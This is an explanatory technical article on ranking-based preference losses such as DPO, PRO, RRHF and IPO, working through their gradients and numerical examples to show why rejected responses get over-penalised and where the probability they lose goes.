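# Over-penalised rejected responses in preference training, and the constraints that keep their scores in range

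## What is a ranking-based preference loss?

A ranking-based preference loss is a formula for training a language model on comparisons between answers. The training data contains two or more answers to the same prompt and a judgement of which is better. The loss falls as the model comes to give the better answer a higher probability than the worse one. These losses spread in 2023 as a simpler substitute for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a separate network to predict human ratings and then train the language model to produce answers with high predicted ratings. Some of these losses can damage a model's ability to write good answers. Explaining how requires their formulas, which use the probability a language model assigns to a piece of text.

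### How a model scores a response

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt and whatever part of the response already exists, the network computes one real number for each token in its vocabulary, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

$$P(\text{token } i) = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

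Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, so the probabilities add to one. For example, if a vocabulary has three tokens with logits 2, 1 and 0, softmax gives them probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit then rises to 3, the probabilities become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04. The second and third tokens each lose more than half their probability even though their logits stay the same. Any increase in one output's probability must be matched by an equal total decrease across the others, and vice versa.

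The probability of a whole response $y$ to a prompt $x$ is the product of its token probabilities, each computed given the tokens before it. Products of many small numbers are awkward, so researchers take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. That sum is the response's *score*:

$$S_\theta(y) = \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}), \qquad s_\theta(y) = \frac{S_\theta(y)}{|y|}$$

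The symbol $\pi_\theta$ stands for the model with parameters $\theta$, $y_t$ for the $t$-th token, $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it, and $|y|$ for the number of tokens. The summed score is $S$, and its average per token is $s$. Perplexity is $e^{-s_\theta(y)}$, so a lower perplexity means a more likely text.

Whether a score sums or averages the token log-probabilities can change which answer ranks higher. If the model gives the three tokens of a short answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.25, their product is 0.05, so the summed score is −3.00, the average is −1.00 and the perplexity is 2.7. A longer answer with six tokens at 0.5 each has a summed score of −4.16, an average of −0.69 and a perplexity of 2, so it ranks below the short answer by sum but above it by average.

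Summing token log-probabilities puts long answers at a disadvantage, because each extra token multiplies the answer's probability by another number below one. This is a problem in practice because the answers people prefer tend to be longer, as Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*. Averaging over tokens removes the disadvantage, but they add that it is unclear how to sample text from the averaged probabilities, so an average score describes a distribution that the model does not use when it writes.

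### The training data and the reference model

Preference training usually follows supervised fine-tuning, in which the model trains on prompts paired with example answers. The fine-tuning loss is the negative summed score of the example answer, $-S_\theta(y)$. Minimising it makes that answer more likely but involves no comparison with other answers. Wang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Making Large Language Models Better Reasoners with Alignment*, argue that this suits reasoning problems badly, because many chains of steps can lead to the right result, but the loss favours only the one in the dataset and suppresses all others, right or wrong. In one of their examples, a fine-tuned model assigns a lower perplexity to an incorrect answer than to a correct one.

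Preference data supplies the missing comparison. A preference pair consists of a prompt, a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$. Papers also call the two responses chosen and rejected, winning and losing, or positive and negative. A "negative score" is therefore the score of a rejected response, although all scores, including those of preferred responses, are zero or below. The judgement may come from human annotators, another model or an answer key. Wang and colleagues, for example, sampled six worked solutions per question from their fine-tuned models and sorted them by whether the final answer was correct. A ranked list extends the pair to several responses in order of quality. Researchers often order these lists with a reward model, a network trained to predict human preference as a single number.

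The source of the responses also matters. They are on-policy if they come from the model in training, and off-policy if they come from another model, a human writer or an existing dataset. RLHF keeps sampling from the model as it changes, whereas a fixed set of responses that the model wrote before training is on-policy at the first step and less so with each update.

Some losses need a *reference model*, a frozen copy of the model from before preference training, normally taken after supervised fine-tuning. Its scores are a baseline, so the loss can measure how much more or less likely a response has become during training instead of how likely it is.

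### The losses

Most pairwise losses can be written as a function of the *margin*, $S_\theta(y^+) - S_\theta(y^-)$, a form that Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) use in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The function decreases as the margin grows, at least near the margin at which training starts. The losses below differ in how they measure the margin and in what happens once it is large.

Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, starts from the objective of RLHF: maximise the reward $r(x,y)$ minus a penalty, with weight $\beta$, for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. That problem has a known exact solution,

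$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add to one. Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ cheaply, since it sums over all possible responses. The trick is to solve the equation for the reward, which comes out as $\beta$ times the change in summed score relative to the reference, plus $\beta \log Z(x)$. The standard Bradley–Terry model of human choice puts the probability that someone prefers $y^+$ to $y^-$ at $\sigma(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-))$, with $\sigma(u) = 1/(1+e^{-u})$. Only the difference of rewards enters, $Z(x)$ is the same for both responses, and it cancels. What remains is a loss that needs no reward model:

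$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,d(y^+) - d(y^-)\,]\big), \qquad d(y) = S_\theta(y) - S_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

The bracket is DPO's margin, measured relative to the reference model. The factor $\beta$ sets how quickly the loss flattens as the margin grows; Rafailov and colleagues used 0.1 by default and 0.5 for summarisation. For a list of $K$ responses, ordered from best to worst, they give the form

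$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{list}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{K-1} \log \frac{e^{\beta d(y_k)}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{\beta d(y_j)}}$$

The formula is a series of softmaxes. The first compares the best response with the whole list. The next leaves that response out and compares the second best with those that remain, and so on down the ranking. With $K = 2$, the formula reduces to the pairwise loss.

Song, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Preference Ranking Optimization for Human Alignment*, use the same series of softmaxes in their method, PRO, but with per-token averages and no reference model. They also wanted a response that is only slightly worse to draw a lighter penalty than one that is much worse, so they divide each score by a temperature that depends on the reward model's ratings:

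$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{PRO}} = -\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} \log \frac{e^{s_\theta(y_k)/T_k^k}}{\sum_{i=k}^{n} e^{s_\theta(y_i)/T_k^i}}, \qquad T_k^i = \frac{1}{r(y_k) - r(y_i)} \ \text{ for } i > k$$

Here $n$ is the length of the list, $r$ is the reward model's rating and $T_k^k$ is the smallest of the temperatures $T_k^i$ for that $k$. On a single pair, both temperatures equal $1/g$, where $g$ is the reward gap, and the loss becomes $\log(1 + e^{-g\,(s_\theta(y^+) - s_\theta(y^-))})$. The reward gap therefore plays roughly the same role in PRO as $\beta$ does in DPO, except that it differs from pair to pair.

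RRHF (Rank Responses to align Human Feedback), which Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *RRHF*, introduced a little earlier, is plainer. It goes through every pair in the list and applies a hinge to the per-token averages:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RRHF}} = \sum_{r(y_i) < r(y_j)} \max\big(0,\ s_\theta(y_i) - s_\theta(y_j)\big)$$

If the worse response $y_i$ scores above the better one $y_j$, the pair adds the difference between their scores to the loss. A correctly ordered pair adds nothing, however small the lead. An older ranking loss for summarisation required a minimum lead, but Yuan and colleagues dropped that requirement because they got good results without it and tuning the minimum took time.

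The loss that matters most for what follows is the plain contrastive one of Wang and colleagues. With $P$ the set of preferred responses to a question and $N$ the set of rejected ones, it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \log\Big[1 + \sum_{y^+ \in P}\ \sum_{y^- \in N} e^{\,s_\theta(y^-) - s_\theta(y^+)}\Big]$$

It uses per-token averages and no reference model. On a single pair, it is the same function as the DPO loss with $\beta = 1$, applied to a different margin. RRHF, PRO and the contrastive loss all differ from DPO in adding a supervised fine-tuning loss, which trains the model directly on a good answer.

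In this example, the preferred and rejected responses each have ten tokens. At the start of training, the model ranks them in the wrong order, with an average score of −1.0 for the preferred response and −0.9 for the rejected one. Partway through training the scores are −0.9 and −1.1, and at the end they are −0.8 and −1.8. The reference model is the model at the start of training, $\beta$ is 0.1 and the reward gap in PRO is 2. The last three columns give the ranking loss without any supervised term.

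| Loss | Score | Reference model | Start | Partway | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | summed | yes | 0.69 | 0.55 | 0.29 |
| PRO | per-token average | no | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| RRHF | per-token average | no | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Plain contrastive | per-token average | no | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0.31 |

Every loss falls as the margin grows. RRHF reaches zero once the order is right and stays there, while the others keep falling but never reach zero at any finite margin. On a single pair, the loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so lowering the rejected response's score reduces the loss exactly as much as raising the preferred response's score by the same amount.

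DPO's loss can fall without the ranking improving. In the example, the model starts with the pair in the wrong order, yet the margin is zero because DPO compares the model with a copy of itself from before training. Chen and colleagues prove that DPO puts a pair in the right order only when its loss drops below $-\log\sigma(\beta c)$, where $c$ is the amount by which the rejected response's summed score exceeds the preferred one's under the reference model. In the example $c$ is 1 and the threshold is 0.64, which is easy to reach. The threshold would be 0.007 if $c$ were 50, which is quite possible for long responses. When they trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, on a public set of preference pairs, DPO had corrected fewer than a tenth of the initially misordered pairs by the point of lowest validation loss.

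### Ranking well and writing well

A model's *ranking accuracy* is the share of pairs in which it scores the preferred response above the rejected one. All of these methods rest on the hope that a model which ranks answers better will also write better ones, and Wang and colleagues found some support for this. They fine-tuned four Llama models on grade-school mathematics and commonsense questions, and checked how often the average score was higher for a correct solution than for an incorrect one. This happened in 68 to 73 per cent of cases for the mathematics and about 62 per cent for the commonsense questions, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The models that ranked better also solved more problems, with correlations of 0.93 and 0.98. However, the study covered only four models, and the larger and newer ones would be expected to do better at both ranking and problem-solving, whatever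 the link between the two.

Other results suggest that a model's ability to rank responses can differ from its ability to write good ones. Yuan and colleagues compared RRHF with PPO, the usual reinforcement learning algorithm in RLHF, starting from the same model. The two trained models' answers earned the same average reward, and human judges split almost evenly, with 27 verdicts for RRHF, 25 for PPO and 48 ties. But the RRHF model ranked 62 per cent of test pairs correctly and the PPO model 46 per cent, hardly better than before training. Chen and colleagues tested four open preference-trained chat models, including Llama 2 7B Chat, and found ranking accuracies of 40 to 42 per cent by summed score and 53 or 54 per cent by per-token average. Researchers at Google DeepMind report in *Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (2024) that models trained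 on a fixed dataset were better at classifying pairs but worse at generating than models trained on their own fresh samples.

Those models date from 2023 and 2024. *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when an assistant should act on a user's remembered preferences, reports a related gap in current models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra. The gap is between how well a model selects an appropriate reply and how well it produces one in the same situation. The parallel is loose because the benchmark tests models by prompting them, not by comparing scores.

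A model can rank responses well and still write badly, because ranking a pair depends only on the probabilities of its two responses, while writing depends on the probabilities of everything the model might produce. Almost none of those possible outputs appear in any preference pair. For example, a model could give the preferred response a probability of $10^{-30}$ and the rejected one $10^{-40}$, which ranks them correctly, and still put nearly all its probability on nonsense.

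Chen and colleagues tracked ranking accuracy and win rate during a single run training Pythia 2.8B with DPO. Win rate measured how often GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the model's answers to a baseline's. Both measures rose early on. As the model's weights moved further from the reference model's, ranking accuracy kept rising but win rate fell, while the loss on held-out pairs was still decreasing.

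## Why does the loss keep lowering the rejected response?

Training changes a model's parameters in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the loss fastest. This direction is given by the gradient, the collection of derivatives of the loss with respect to every parameter. A ranking loss depends on the parameters only through the scores of the responses, so its gradient shows how strongly each step pushes each score up or down, and whether the push ever stops.

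### The two pushes in DPO

Let $m$ be $\beta$ times DPO's margin, $m = \beta\,[d(y^+) - d(y^-)]$, so that the loss is $-\log\sigma(m)$. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(m)$ with respect to $m$ is $-\sigma(-m)$. The preferred response's summed score enters $m$ with coefficient $\beta$ and the rejected one's with coefficient $-\beta$, while the reference model's scores are constants. The chain rule then gives

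$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-m)\,\big[\nabla_\theta S_\theta(y^+) - \nabla_\theta S_\theta(y^-)\big]$$

Each gradient descent step raises the preferred response's score and lowers the rejected response's score, with the same weight $\beta\sigma(-m)$. The sigmoid factor $\sigma(-m)$ is one half at the start of training, when the model and its reference copy are identical, and shrinks as the margin $m$ grows. Rafailov and colleagues consider this factor essential. When they replaced it with a constant weight, the trained model answered summarisation prompts with the word "when" repeated dozens of times, which they attributed to lowering the rejected response's likelihood without any constraint.

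At the usual $\beta$ of 0.1, the factor shrinks slowly. The table shows one pair in which the preferred response's score stays fixed while the rejected response's summed score falls. Scores are in nats (natural-log units), so a fall of one nat divides the probability by about 2.7.

| Fall in rejected score (nats) | Rejected response less likely by a factor of | $m$ | Loss | $\sigma(-m)$ | Push, $\beta\sigma(-m)$ |
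|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.050 |
| 10 | 22,000 | 1 | 0.313 | 0.269 | 0.027 |
| 30 | $10^{13}$ | 3 | 0.049 | 0.047 | 0.0047 |
| 50 | $5 \times 10^{21}$ | 5 | 0.0067 | 0.0067 | 0.00067 |

Even when the rejected response has become 22,000 times less likely, the loss still pushes it down more than half as hard as it did at the start. That factor is a fall of 10 nats in log-probability, which makes each token only about 5 per cent less likely if it is spread evenly over 200 tokens. If the fall is concentrated in a few tokens, those tokens change far more.

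### A difference with no fixed level

DPO's loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same amount to both leaves the loss unchanged. In the example above, the loss drops from 0.693 to 0.313 if the rejected score falls by 10 nats and the preferred score stays the same. It drops by the same amount if the preferred score rises by 5 and the rejected score falls by 5, which makes the preferred response more likely. It also drops by that amount if the preferred score falls by 5 and the rejected score falls by 15, even though the preferred response becomes less likely.

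The same property holds for ranked lists, where the pushes on all the responses add up to zero but can differ in size. Differentiating DPO's list loss for four responses at the start of training gives an upward push of $0.75\beta$ on the best response and $0.42\beta$ on the second, and a downward push of $0.08\beta$ on the third and $1.08\beta$ on the last. The worst response gets the strongest push because it loses every comparison.

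Rafailov and colleagues prove that adding any function of the prompt to a reward leaves every preference probability unchanged, so preferences do not determine the reward's absolute level. They call this a known under-specification of preference models. It does no harm in their theory, because a language model's probabilities over all possible responses must sum to one, and this requirement picks out a single model from each family of equivalent rewards.

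The argument needs a sum over every response, but a dataset contains only a few for each prompt. In *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Kim, Bai and colleagues (2025) show that a model that minimises the DPO loss still does so if we multiply the probabilities of all the responses the dataset could contain for a prompt by the same factor. We can distribute the remaining probability among all other responses in any way, including to gibberish.

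This result identifies which models have a low loss, but training may not reach the bad ones. The gradient does not directly lower the preferred response's score. But if something else in the network lowers both scores together, the loss does not counteract this.

### Does the rejected response dominate the update?

Cho, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking DPO*, argue that the two pushes are far from equal and that the rejected response comes to dominate training. They take the derivative of the loss with respect to the rejected response's probability instead of its logarithm:

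$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}}{\partial \pi_\theta(y^-)} = \frac{\beta\,\sigma(-m)}{\pi_\theta(y^-)}$$

For any $\beta$ below one, this derivative grows without limit as the probability in the denominator approaches zero. Cho and colleagues conclude that the updates become unbounded and unstable, so their method, Bounded-DPO, sets a lower bound on the denominator.

The derivative is correct, but training adjusts the parameters rather than the probability directly. A parameter's effect on a probability is proportional to that probability, since $\nabla_\theta \pi = \pi\,\nabla_\theta \log\pi$, so the factor $\pi$ cancels the factor $1/\pi$. The remaining coefficient of $\nabla_\theta \log\pi$ is $\beta\sigma(-m)$ in size, which never exceeds $\beta$ however unlikely the response becomes. Cho and colleagues give this same gradient, with equal weights, elsewhere in their paper.

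A step that changes two responses' logits equally can still lower the rejected response's log-probability more than it raises the preferred one's. Suppose each response is a single token, and the preferred token has a probability of 0.4 and the rejected one 0.1, the reference values that Cho and colleagues use in their plots of the loss. The softmax denominator is the same for both and cancels from the margin, so a step on the logits raises the preferred logit exactly as much as it lowers the rejected one. If each logit moves by 0.1, the preferred probability rises from 0.400 to 0.428 and the rejected probability falls from 0.100 to 0.088. The preferred response changes more in probability, but its log-probability rises by only 0.07 nats, while the rejected response's falls by 0.13.

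The rejected response does move further on the scale that the loss uses, but for a different reason from the one Cho and colleagues give. A score can't rise above zero, which corresponds to a probability of one, but it can fall without limit. Raising the preferred response's probability from 0.4 to 1 would add only 0.92 nats to the margin, which barely lowers the loss at $\beta = 0.1$. Lowering the rejected response's score can add any amount. In Cho and colleagues' plots, the DPO loss is lowest where the rejected probability is close to zero, almost regardless of the preferred probability. A long preferred response's score can rise further, because a summed score of −100 could in principle rise by 100 nats, although the model would have to memorise the response word for word to reach zero.

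### When the push stops

For a pair that one person has judged once, the push never stops, because $\sigma(-m)$ is positive at every finite margin.

Disagreement between judges changes this. Suppose many people compare the same two responses and a fraction $p$ of them choose $y^+$. The average loss is $-p\log\sigma(m) - (1-p)\log\sigma(-m)$, and its derivative with respect to $m$ is $\sigma(m) - p$. The push stops when $\sigma(m) = p$, that is, when

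$$d(y^+) - d(y^-) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

With $p = 0.8$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the target margin is about 14 nats. If the margin overshoots, the dissenting votes outweigh the others and raise the rejected response's probability again. The target is 46 nats with $p = 0.99$ and infinite with $p = 1$.

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, identified a basic weakness of DPO. When one response is always preferred, the optimal model gives the other a probability of zero, whatever the value of $\beta$. $\beta$ is supposed to control the penalty for drifting from the reference model, but here that penalty has no effect on the optimal model. They add that a small sample can make a contested preference look unanimous. If 80 per cent of people prefer a response, three judges will all choose it about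 half the time, and with only one judge the preference will always look unanimous.

To illustrate this, Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues trained tiny models that choose among three options, with no text involved. After three consistent comparisons, DPO put all its probability on the top option at every strength of regularisation. When an option had no recorded win, DPO drove its probability to zero. They expect this second problem to be much more common in real data, because most possible responses appear rarely or once, and many of those will never win. The toy runs took 18,000 steps to fit three numbers, so they show what the loss eventually produces, not how close a language model gets to it in an ordinary run. Developers can limit the damage by stopping training early. RLHF is also protected because its separate reward model usually underfits, and so gives finite rewards even to responses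 that always win.

For a response that appears in several pairs, Kim and colleagues compare the share of its comparisons that it won with the share that the current model implies, which is the average of $\sigma(\beta\,[d(y) - d(y')])$ over its opponents $y'$. A training step makes the response more likely if the real share is higher than the implied share, and less likely if it is lower. A response that won three of its four comparisons becomes more likely until the implied share reaches 75 per cent. A response that lost its only comparison has a real share of zero, but the implied share is always above zero, so every step makes the response less likely.

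The condition assumes that training can change the probability of each response without affecting the others. But in a language model, responses with similar wording share parameters. Kim and colleagues found that one training step on a single pair also raised the probability of a response similar in meaning to the preferred one. When they trained on a whole dataset, many preferred responses became less likely, contrary to the simple prediction.

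### Brakes built into the losses

Wang and colleagues argue that DPO, RRHF and PRO each contain something that limits the downward push on the rejected response, but that weakening this push is not enough. The derivatives of the losses on a single pair show that these limits work quite differently. The table also includes IPO, which Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues designed to have a finite target. Here $g$ is PRO's reward gap, and $\tau$ is the weight on IPO's penalty for drifting from the reference model.

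| Loss | Downward push on the rejected score | Score | When the push ends, with one label |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | $\beta\,\sigma(-m)$ | summed | never |
| PRO | $g\,\sigma\big(-g\,[s_\theta(y^+) - s_\theta(y^-)]\big)$ | per-token average | never |
| RRHF | 1 while the order is wrong | per-token average | when the order is right |
| IPO | $2\,\big(\tfrac{1}{2\tau} - [d(y^+) - d(y^-)]\big)$ | summed | at a margin of $\tfrac{1}{2\tau}$, where it reverses |

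A small $\beta$ is a poor way to keep a rejected response's score in range. Wang and colleagues treat it as DPO's means of slowing the fall in that score, and point out that it slows the rise of the preferred response just as much. A bigger difficulty is that a smaller $\beta$ makes the push weaker at first but also makes it last longer. At $\beta = 1$ the push starts ten times stronger than at $\beta = 0.1$, but it becomes the weaker of the two once the rejected response has dropped about 3 nats. After a drop of 10 nats, the push at $\beta = 0.1$ is nearly 600 times stronger. The finite targets for contested pairs are also ten times further away at $\beta = 0.1$. The initial weakness matters less than it seems, because Rafailov and colleagues trained with RMSprop, an optimiser that divides each parameter's gradient by its recent typical size and so largely undoes a uniform reduction.

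RRHF does the opposite. Its hinge loss pushes at full strength until the pair is in the right order, then stops. Wang and colleagues object that the weight of 1 is the same for slight and gross errors, and may be too large. Comparing it directly with DPO's 0.05 is misleading because RRHF averages scores over tokens. For a response of 100 tokens, a weight of 1 on the average is a weight of 0.01 on the sum. The weights do add up across pairs, so the worst of eight responses can receive seven pushes at once. When Wang and colleagues reduced the weight, the model still did worse than with no ranking loss. The hinge also doesn't constrain the absolute level of the scores, since it is zero for any correctly ordered pair, including one whose scores have both collapsed.

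PRO's temperatures make the push depend on the reward gap. If the two scores are equal, a gap of 0.5 gives a push of 0.25 and a gap of 4 gives a push of 2. In lists with unequal gaps, PRO multiplies the best response's score by the largest gap and each other response's score by its own, smaller gap, so lowering all the scores by the same amount increases the loss. This gives PRO some resistance to a general collapse that the other losses lack, but it sets no lower limit for any one rejected response.

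IPO, short for Identity Preference Optimization, changes the goal itself. In the theory behind DPO, the reward for winning is the log-odds of the preference, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which goes to infinity as $p$ approaches one. IPO uses the probability $p$ directly, which can't exceed one, so the drift penalty always carries some weight. The resulting loss on a pair is a squared error:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \Big(d(y^+) - d(y^-) - \frac{1}{2\tau}\Big)^2$$

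With $\tau = 0.1$, IPO's target is 5 nats. If the preferred response's probability doesn't change, the rejected one becomes about 150 times less likely before the loss stops lowering it. Suppose there are only two possible responses, equally likely at first, and everyone prefers the same one. DPO eventually gives the preferred response a probability of 1 at any $\beta$, while IPO gives it 0.993 with $\tau = 0.1$ and 0.62 with $\tau = 1$. *Safety Alignment of LMs via Non-cooperative Games* (2025) uses IPO in one of its training methods on the grounds that DPO's unbounded reward can overwhelm the drift penalty.

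IPO targets a finite difference, but *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling* (2023) points out that this keeps only the ratio of the two probabilities near the reference model's ratio, without keeping either probability near its own reference value. If the preferred response's log-probability falls by 45 nats and the rejected response's falls by 50, the IPO loss at $\tau = 0.1$ is exactly zero.

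### Targets below zero

DPO measures progress relative to the reference model, so its loss can fall while the model still ranks the rejected response above the preferred one. Chen and colleagues showed that IPO has the same weakness. If the reference model scores the rejected response above the preferred one by more than $1/(2\tau)$, a model with zero IPO loss on the pair still ranks it wrongly.

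Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, recast DPO's version of this problem as a target margin that can be negative. Let $\delta_\theta = S_\theta(y^+) - S_\theta(y^-)$ be the model's raw score difference, and $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ the same difference under the reference model. They prove that

$$\lim_{\beta\to\infty} \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = \max(0,\ \delta_{\text{ref}} - \delta_\theta)$$

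The limiting loss is a hinge that becomes zero once $\delta_\theta$ reaches $\delta_{\text{ref}}$. If the reference model favours the rejected response by 50 nats, the target $\delta_{\text{ref}}$ is −50, and a model that still favours the rejected response by 49 nats has a limiting loss of zero.

The limit applies to a very large $\beta$. At 0.1, the push fades gradually and continues past the target. In the example, it has shrunk to about one seventy-fifth of its initial strength by the time the two responses draw level. Yang and colleagues say a model can get trapped in this region, where the loss has improved but the order is still wrong. For a pair with a single label, the push never quite vanishes, so a trapped model still progresses, but very slowly.

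The same formula applies to pairs that the reference model already ranks correctly. Even if the reference model favours the preferred response by 50 nats, training begins at $m = 0$ with a sigmoid factor of one half. DPO's first step therefore gives the same weight to lowering a rejected response that the model would almost never write as to lowering one that it strongly favours. This can lead to *over-penalisation*, which means lowering a rejected response beyond the point where doing so helps the model's behaviour.

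Yang and colleagues also claim that DPO and RLHF pursue different objectives when the reference model disagrees strongly enough with the human labels, specifically when $\delta_{\text{ref}} \le -\Delta r/\beta$, where $\Delta r$ is the true difference in reward. This is hard to reconcile with a proof by Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues that the two methods share the same optimum whenever finite rewards fit the preferences best, regardless of how the reference model ranks the pair. Yang and colleagues accept that RLHF's own optimum also favours the rejected response in these cases, because the drift penalty outweighs the reward. The wrong ranking therefore seems to result from staying close to a bad reference model, which both methods do.

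Their remedy, Constrained Preference Optimization, subtracts a positive amount from $m$ before applying the sigmoid, which raises the target above zero. The amount is $\gamma\,[1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+) + 1/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-)]$, where $\gamma$ is a constant. For whole responses, these inverse probabilities can exceed $10^{30}$ and differ enormously between short and long answers, so it is hard to choose a single value of $\gamma$. Yang and colleagues tested the method on Llama-3-8B-Instruct using two benchmarks in which a model compares answers with a baseline's. Its win rate on Arena-Hard was 32.6 per cent, compared with 28.9 for DPO, with a narrow gap between the 90 per cent confidence intervals. On AlpacaEval 2, after a correction for answer length, it scored 26.6 per cent, DPO 25.1 and IPO 20.4, so IPO's finite target did not produce better answers here.

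A higher target also makes the penalty harder to limit. Subtracting from $m$ makes $\sigma(-m)$ larger at every margin, so the corrected loss pushes rejected responses down harder and for longer than DPO does.

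## Where does the probability taken from rejected responses go?

A model's probabilities add up to one, so making a rejected response less likely must make something else more likely. Ideally, the preferred response and others like it would gain. In *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, Ren and Sutherland (2024) tracked the scores of many kinds of response while they trained small language models with DPO. Every kind became less likely, including the preferred responses. They explain this by the *squeezing effect*, in which pushing down an already unlikely response moves probability mainly to the most likely output and away from the rest.

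### A model with four outputs

Suppose a model chooses among four outputs with probabilities 0.80, 0.15, 0.049 and 0.001. The output at 0.15 is the preferred response and the one at 0.001 is the rejected response. A training step now lowers the log-probability of the rejected output, and the loss asks for nothing else. That log-probability is

$$\log p_r = z_r - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

where $z_r$ is the rejected output's logit. There are two ways to lower it. One is to reduce $z_r$, and the other is to raise the other logits, which makes the sum larger. Gradient descent does both at once. With step size $\eta$, the logits change by

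$$\Delta z_r = -\eta\,(1 - p_r), \qquad \Delta z_j = \eta\, p_j \ \text{ for every other output } j$$

Each of the other logits rises in proportion to its output's current probability, because raising the logit of a likely output enlarges the sum the most. With $\eta = 1$, the step has this result:

| Output | Probability before | Change in logit | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | 0.800 | +0.800 | 0.887 |
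| Preferred | 0.150 | +0.150 | 0.087 |
| Other | 0.049 | +0.049 | 0.026 |
| Rejected | 0.001 | −0.999 | 0.0002 |

The preferred output lost about 42 per cent of its probability, although nothing in the loss pushed it down. Its logit went up, but the leading output's logit went up by more. The rejected output lost only 0.0008, less than 1 per cent of what the leading output gained. The rest of that gain came from the preferred output and the two outputs that were not part of the loss. A second step of the same kind would reduce the preferred output's probability to 0.042.

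The result is very different if the rejected output is the one with probability 0.80. Its logit falls by 0.2, the other three rise slightly, and the probabilities become 0.743, 0.198, 0.058 and 0.001. The preferred output gains probability, as intended.

A formula for small steps covers both cases. The log-probability of any output $i$ other than the rejected one changes by approximately

$$\eta\,\Big(p_i + p_r - \sum_j p_j^2\Big)$$

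so the output gains only if its probability exceeds $\sum_j p_j^2 - p_r$. When the rejected output is the one at 0.001, this threshold is 0.664, and only the leading output is above it. When the rejected output is the one at 0.80, the threshold is negative and every other output gains. The sum of squares is large when a few outputs hold most of the probability, so squeezing is worst when the model's predictions are sharply peaked and the rejected response is unlikely. If the model spread its probability evenly over three outputs at 0.333 each, with the rejected one at 0.001, all three would gain.

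Ren and Sutherland prove that, in this kind of model, the probability of the rejected output always falls and that of the most likely other output always rises. They use this effect to explain why off-policy preference data tends to give worse results than on-policy data. Pretrained models usually make peaked predictions, and the model in training would often be unlikely to write a response that came from a human or another model. Responses it sampled itself are more likely by construction, so lowering their probability does less damage to the probabilities of other responses.

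A step of size 1 is far larger than a real update. Smaller steps move the probabilities in the same direction, but it takes many of them to have an effect this large.

### When the two pushes cancel

The example only lowers the rejected response, whereas DPO also raises the preferred response in the same step. This upward push raises the preferred logit by $\eta(1-p)$, where $p$ is the preferred output's probability, and lowers every other logit in proportion to its own output's probability. The downward push has exactly the opposite side effects, so the two pushes together raise the preferred logit by $\eta$, lower the rejected logit by $\eta$ and leave the others unchanged. Starting from the original probabilities, a combined step with $\eta = 1$ gives 0.636, 0.324, 0.039 and 0.0003. The preferred output's probability more than doubles, and the leading output's probability falls.

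For single-token responses to the same prompt, with logits that training can change independently, DPO does not squeeze. Ren (2025) accepts this in his doctoral thesis, *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, and notes that Razin and colleagues had also found the one-step analysis insufficient. The 2024 paper obscured the problem by simplifying DPO's gradient. It dropped the terms containing the model's current probabilities, on the grounds that the model barely separates the two responses early in training. Those terms, which the thesis keeps, cause the squeezing, so the simplified formula leaves it out.

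In a real language model the cancellation is incomplete, partly because the two responses soon stop sharing a prefix. Ren's example is a preferred response that begins "I think" and a rejected one that begins "I don't believe". At "I", the two pushes are equal and opposite, so nothing changes. At the next token, the prefix is still the same, so the upward push on "think" and the downward push on "don't" apply to the same prediction and their side effects cancel as in the example above (though Ren counts only the opening token). After that, the prefixes differ. The loss lowers the probability of "believe" after "I don't" with no upward push on that prediction, as in the one-sided step. If "believe" was an unlikely continuation, most of the probability it loses goes to whatever was already most likely after "I don't".

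That would hardly matter to the preferred response if the model stored each prediction separately. But a language model computes all of its predictions with the same parameters, so a change after one prefix also affects predictions after others. Ren and Sutherland write the effect of one training step on some other prediction as a product of three factors:

$$\Delta \log \pi \approx -\eta\, A\, K\, G$$

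$G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the logits at the token in training. $K$ measures how far that update carries over to the other prediction, and is large when the two predictions depend on the parameters in similar ways. $A$ adjusts the result so that the probabilities still add to one. For example, training a small handwritten-digit classifier on a picture of a 4 also makes it more likely to label a similar-looking 9 as a 4. In DPO, $K$ determines how far the one-sided pushes from the rejected response carry over to the preferred response and to other prompts, which depends partly on how similar the model's internal representations of the texts are.

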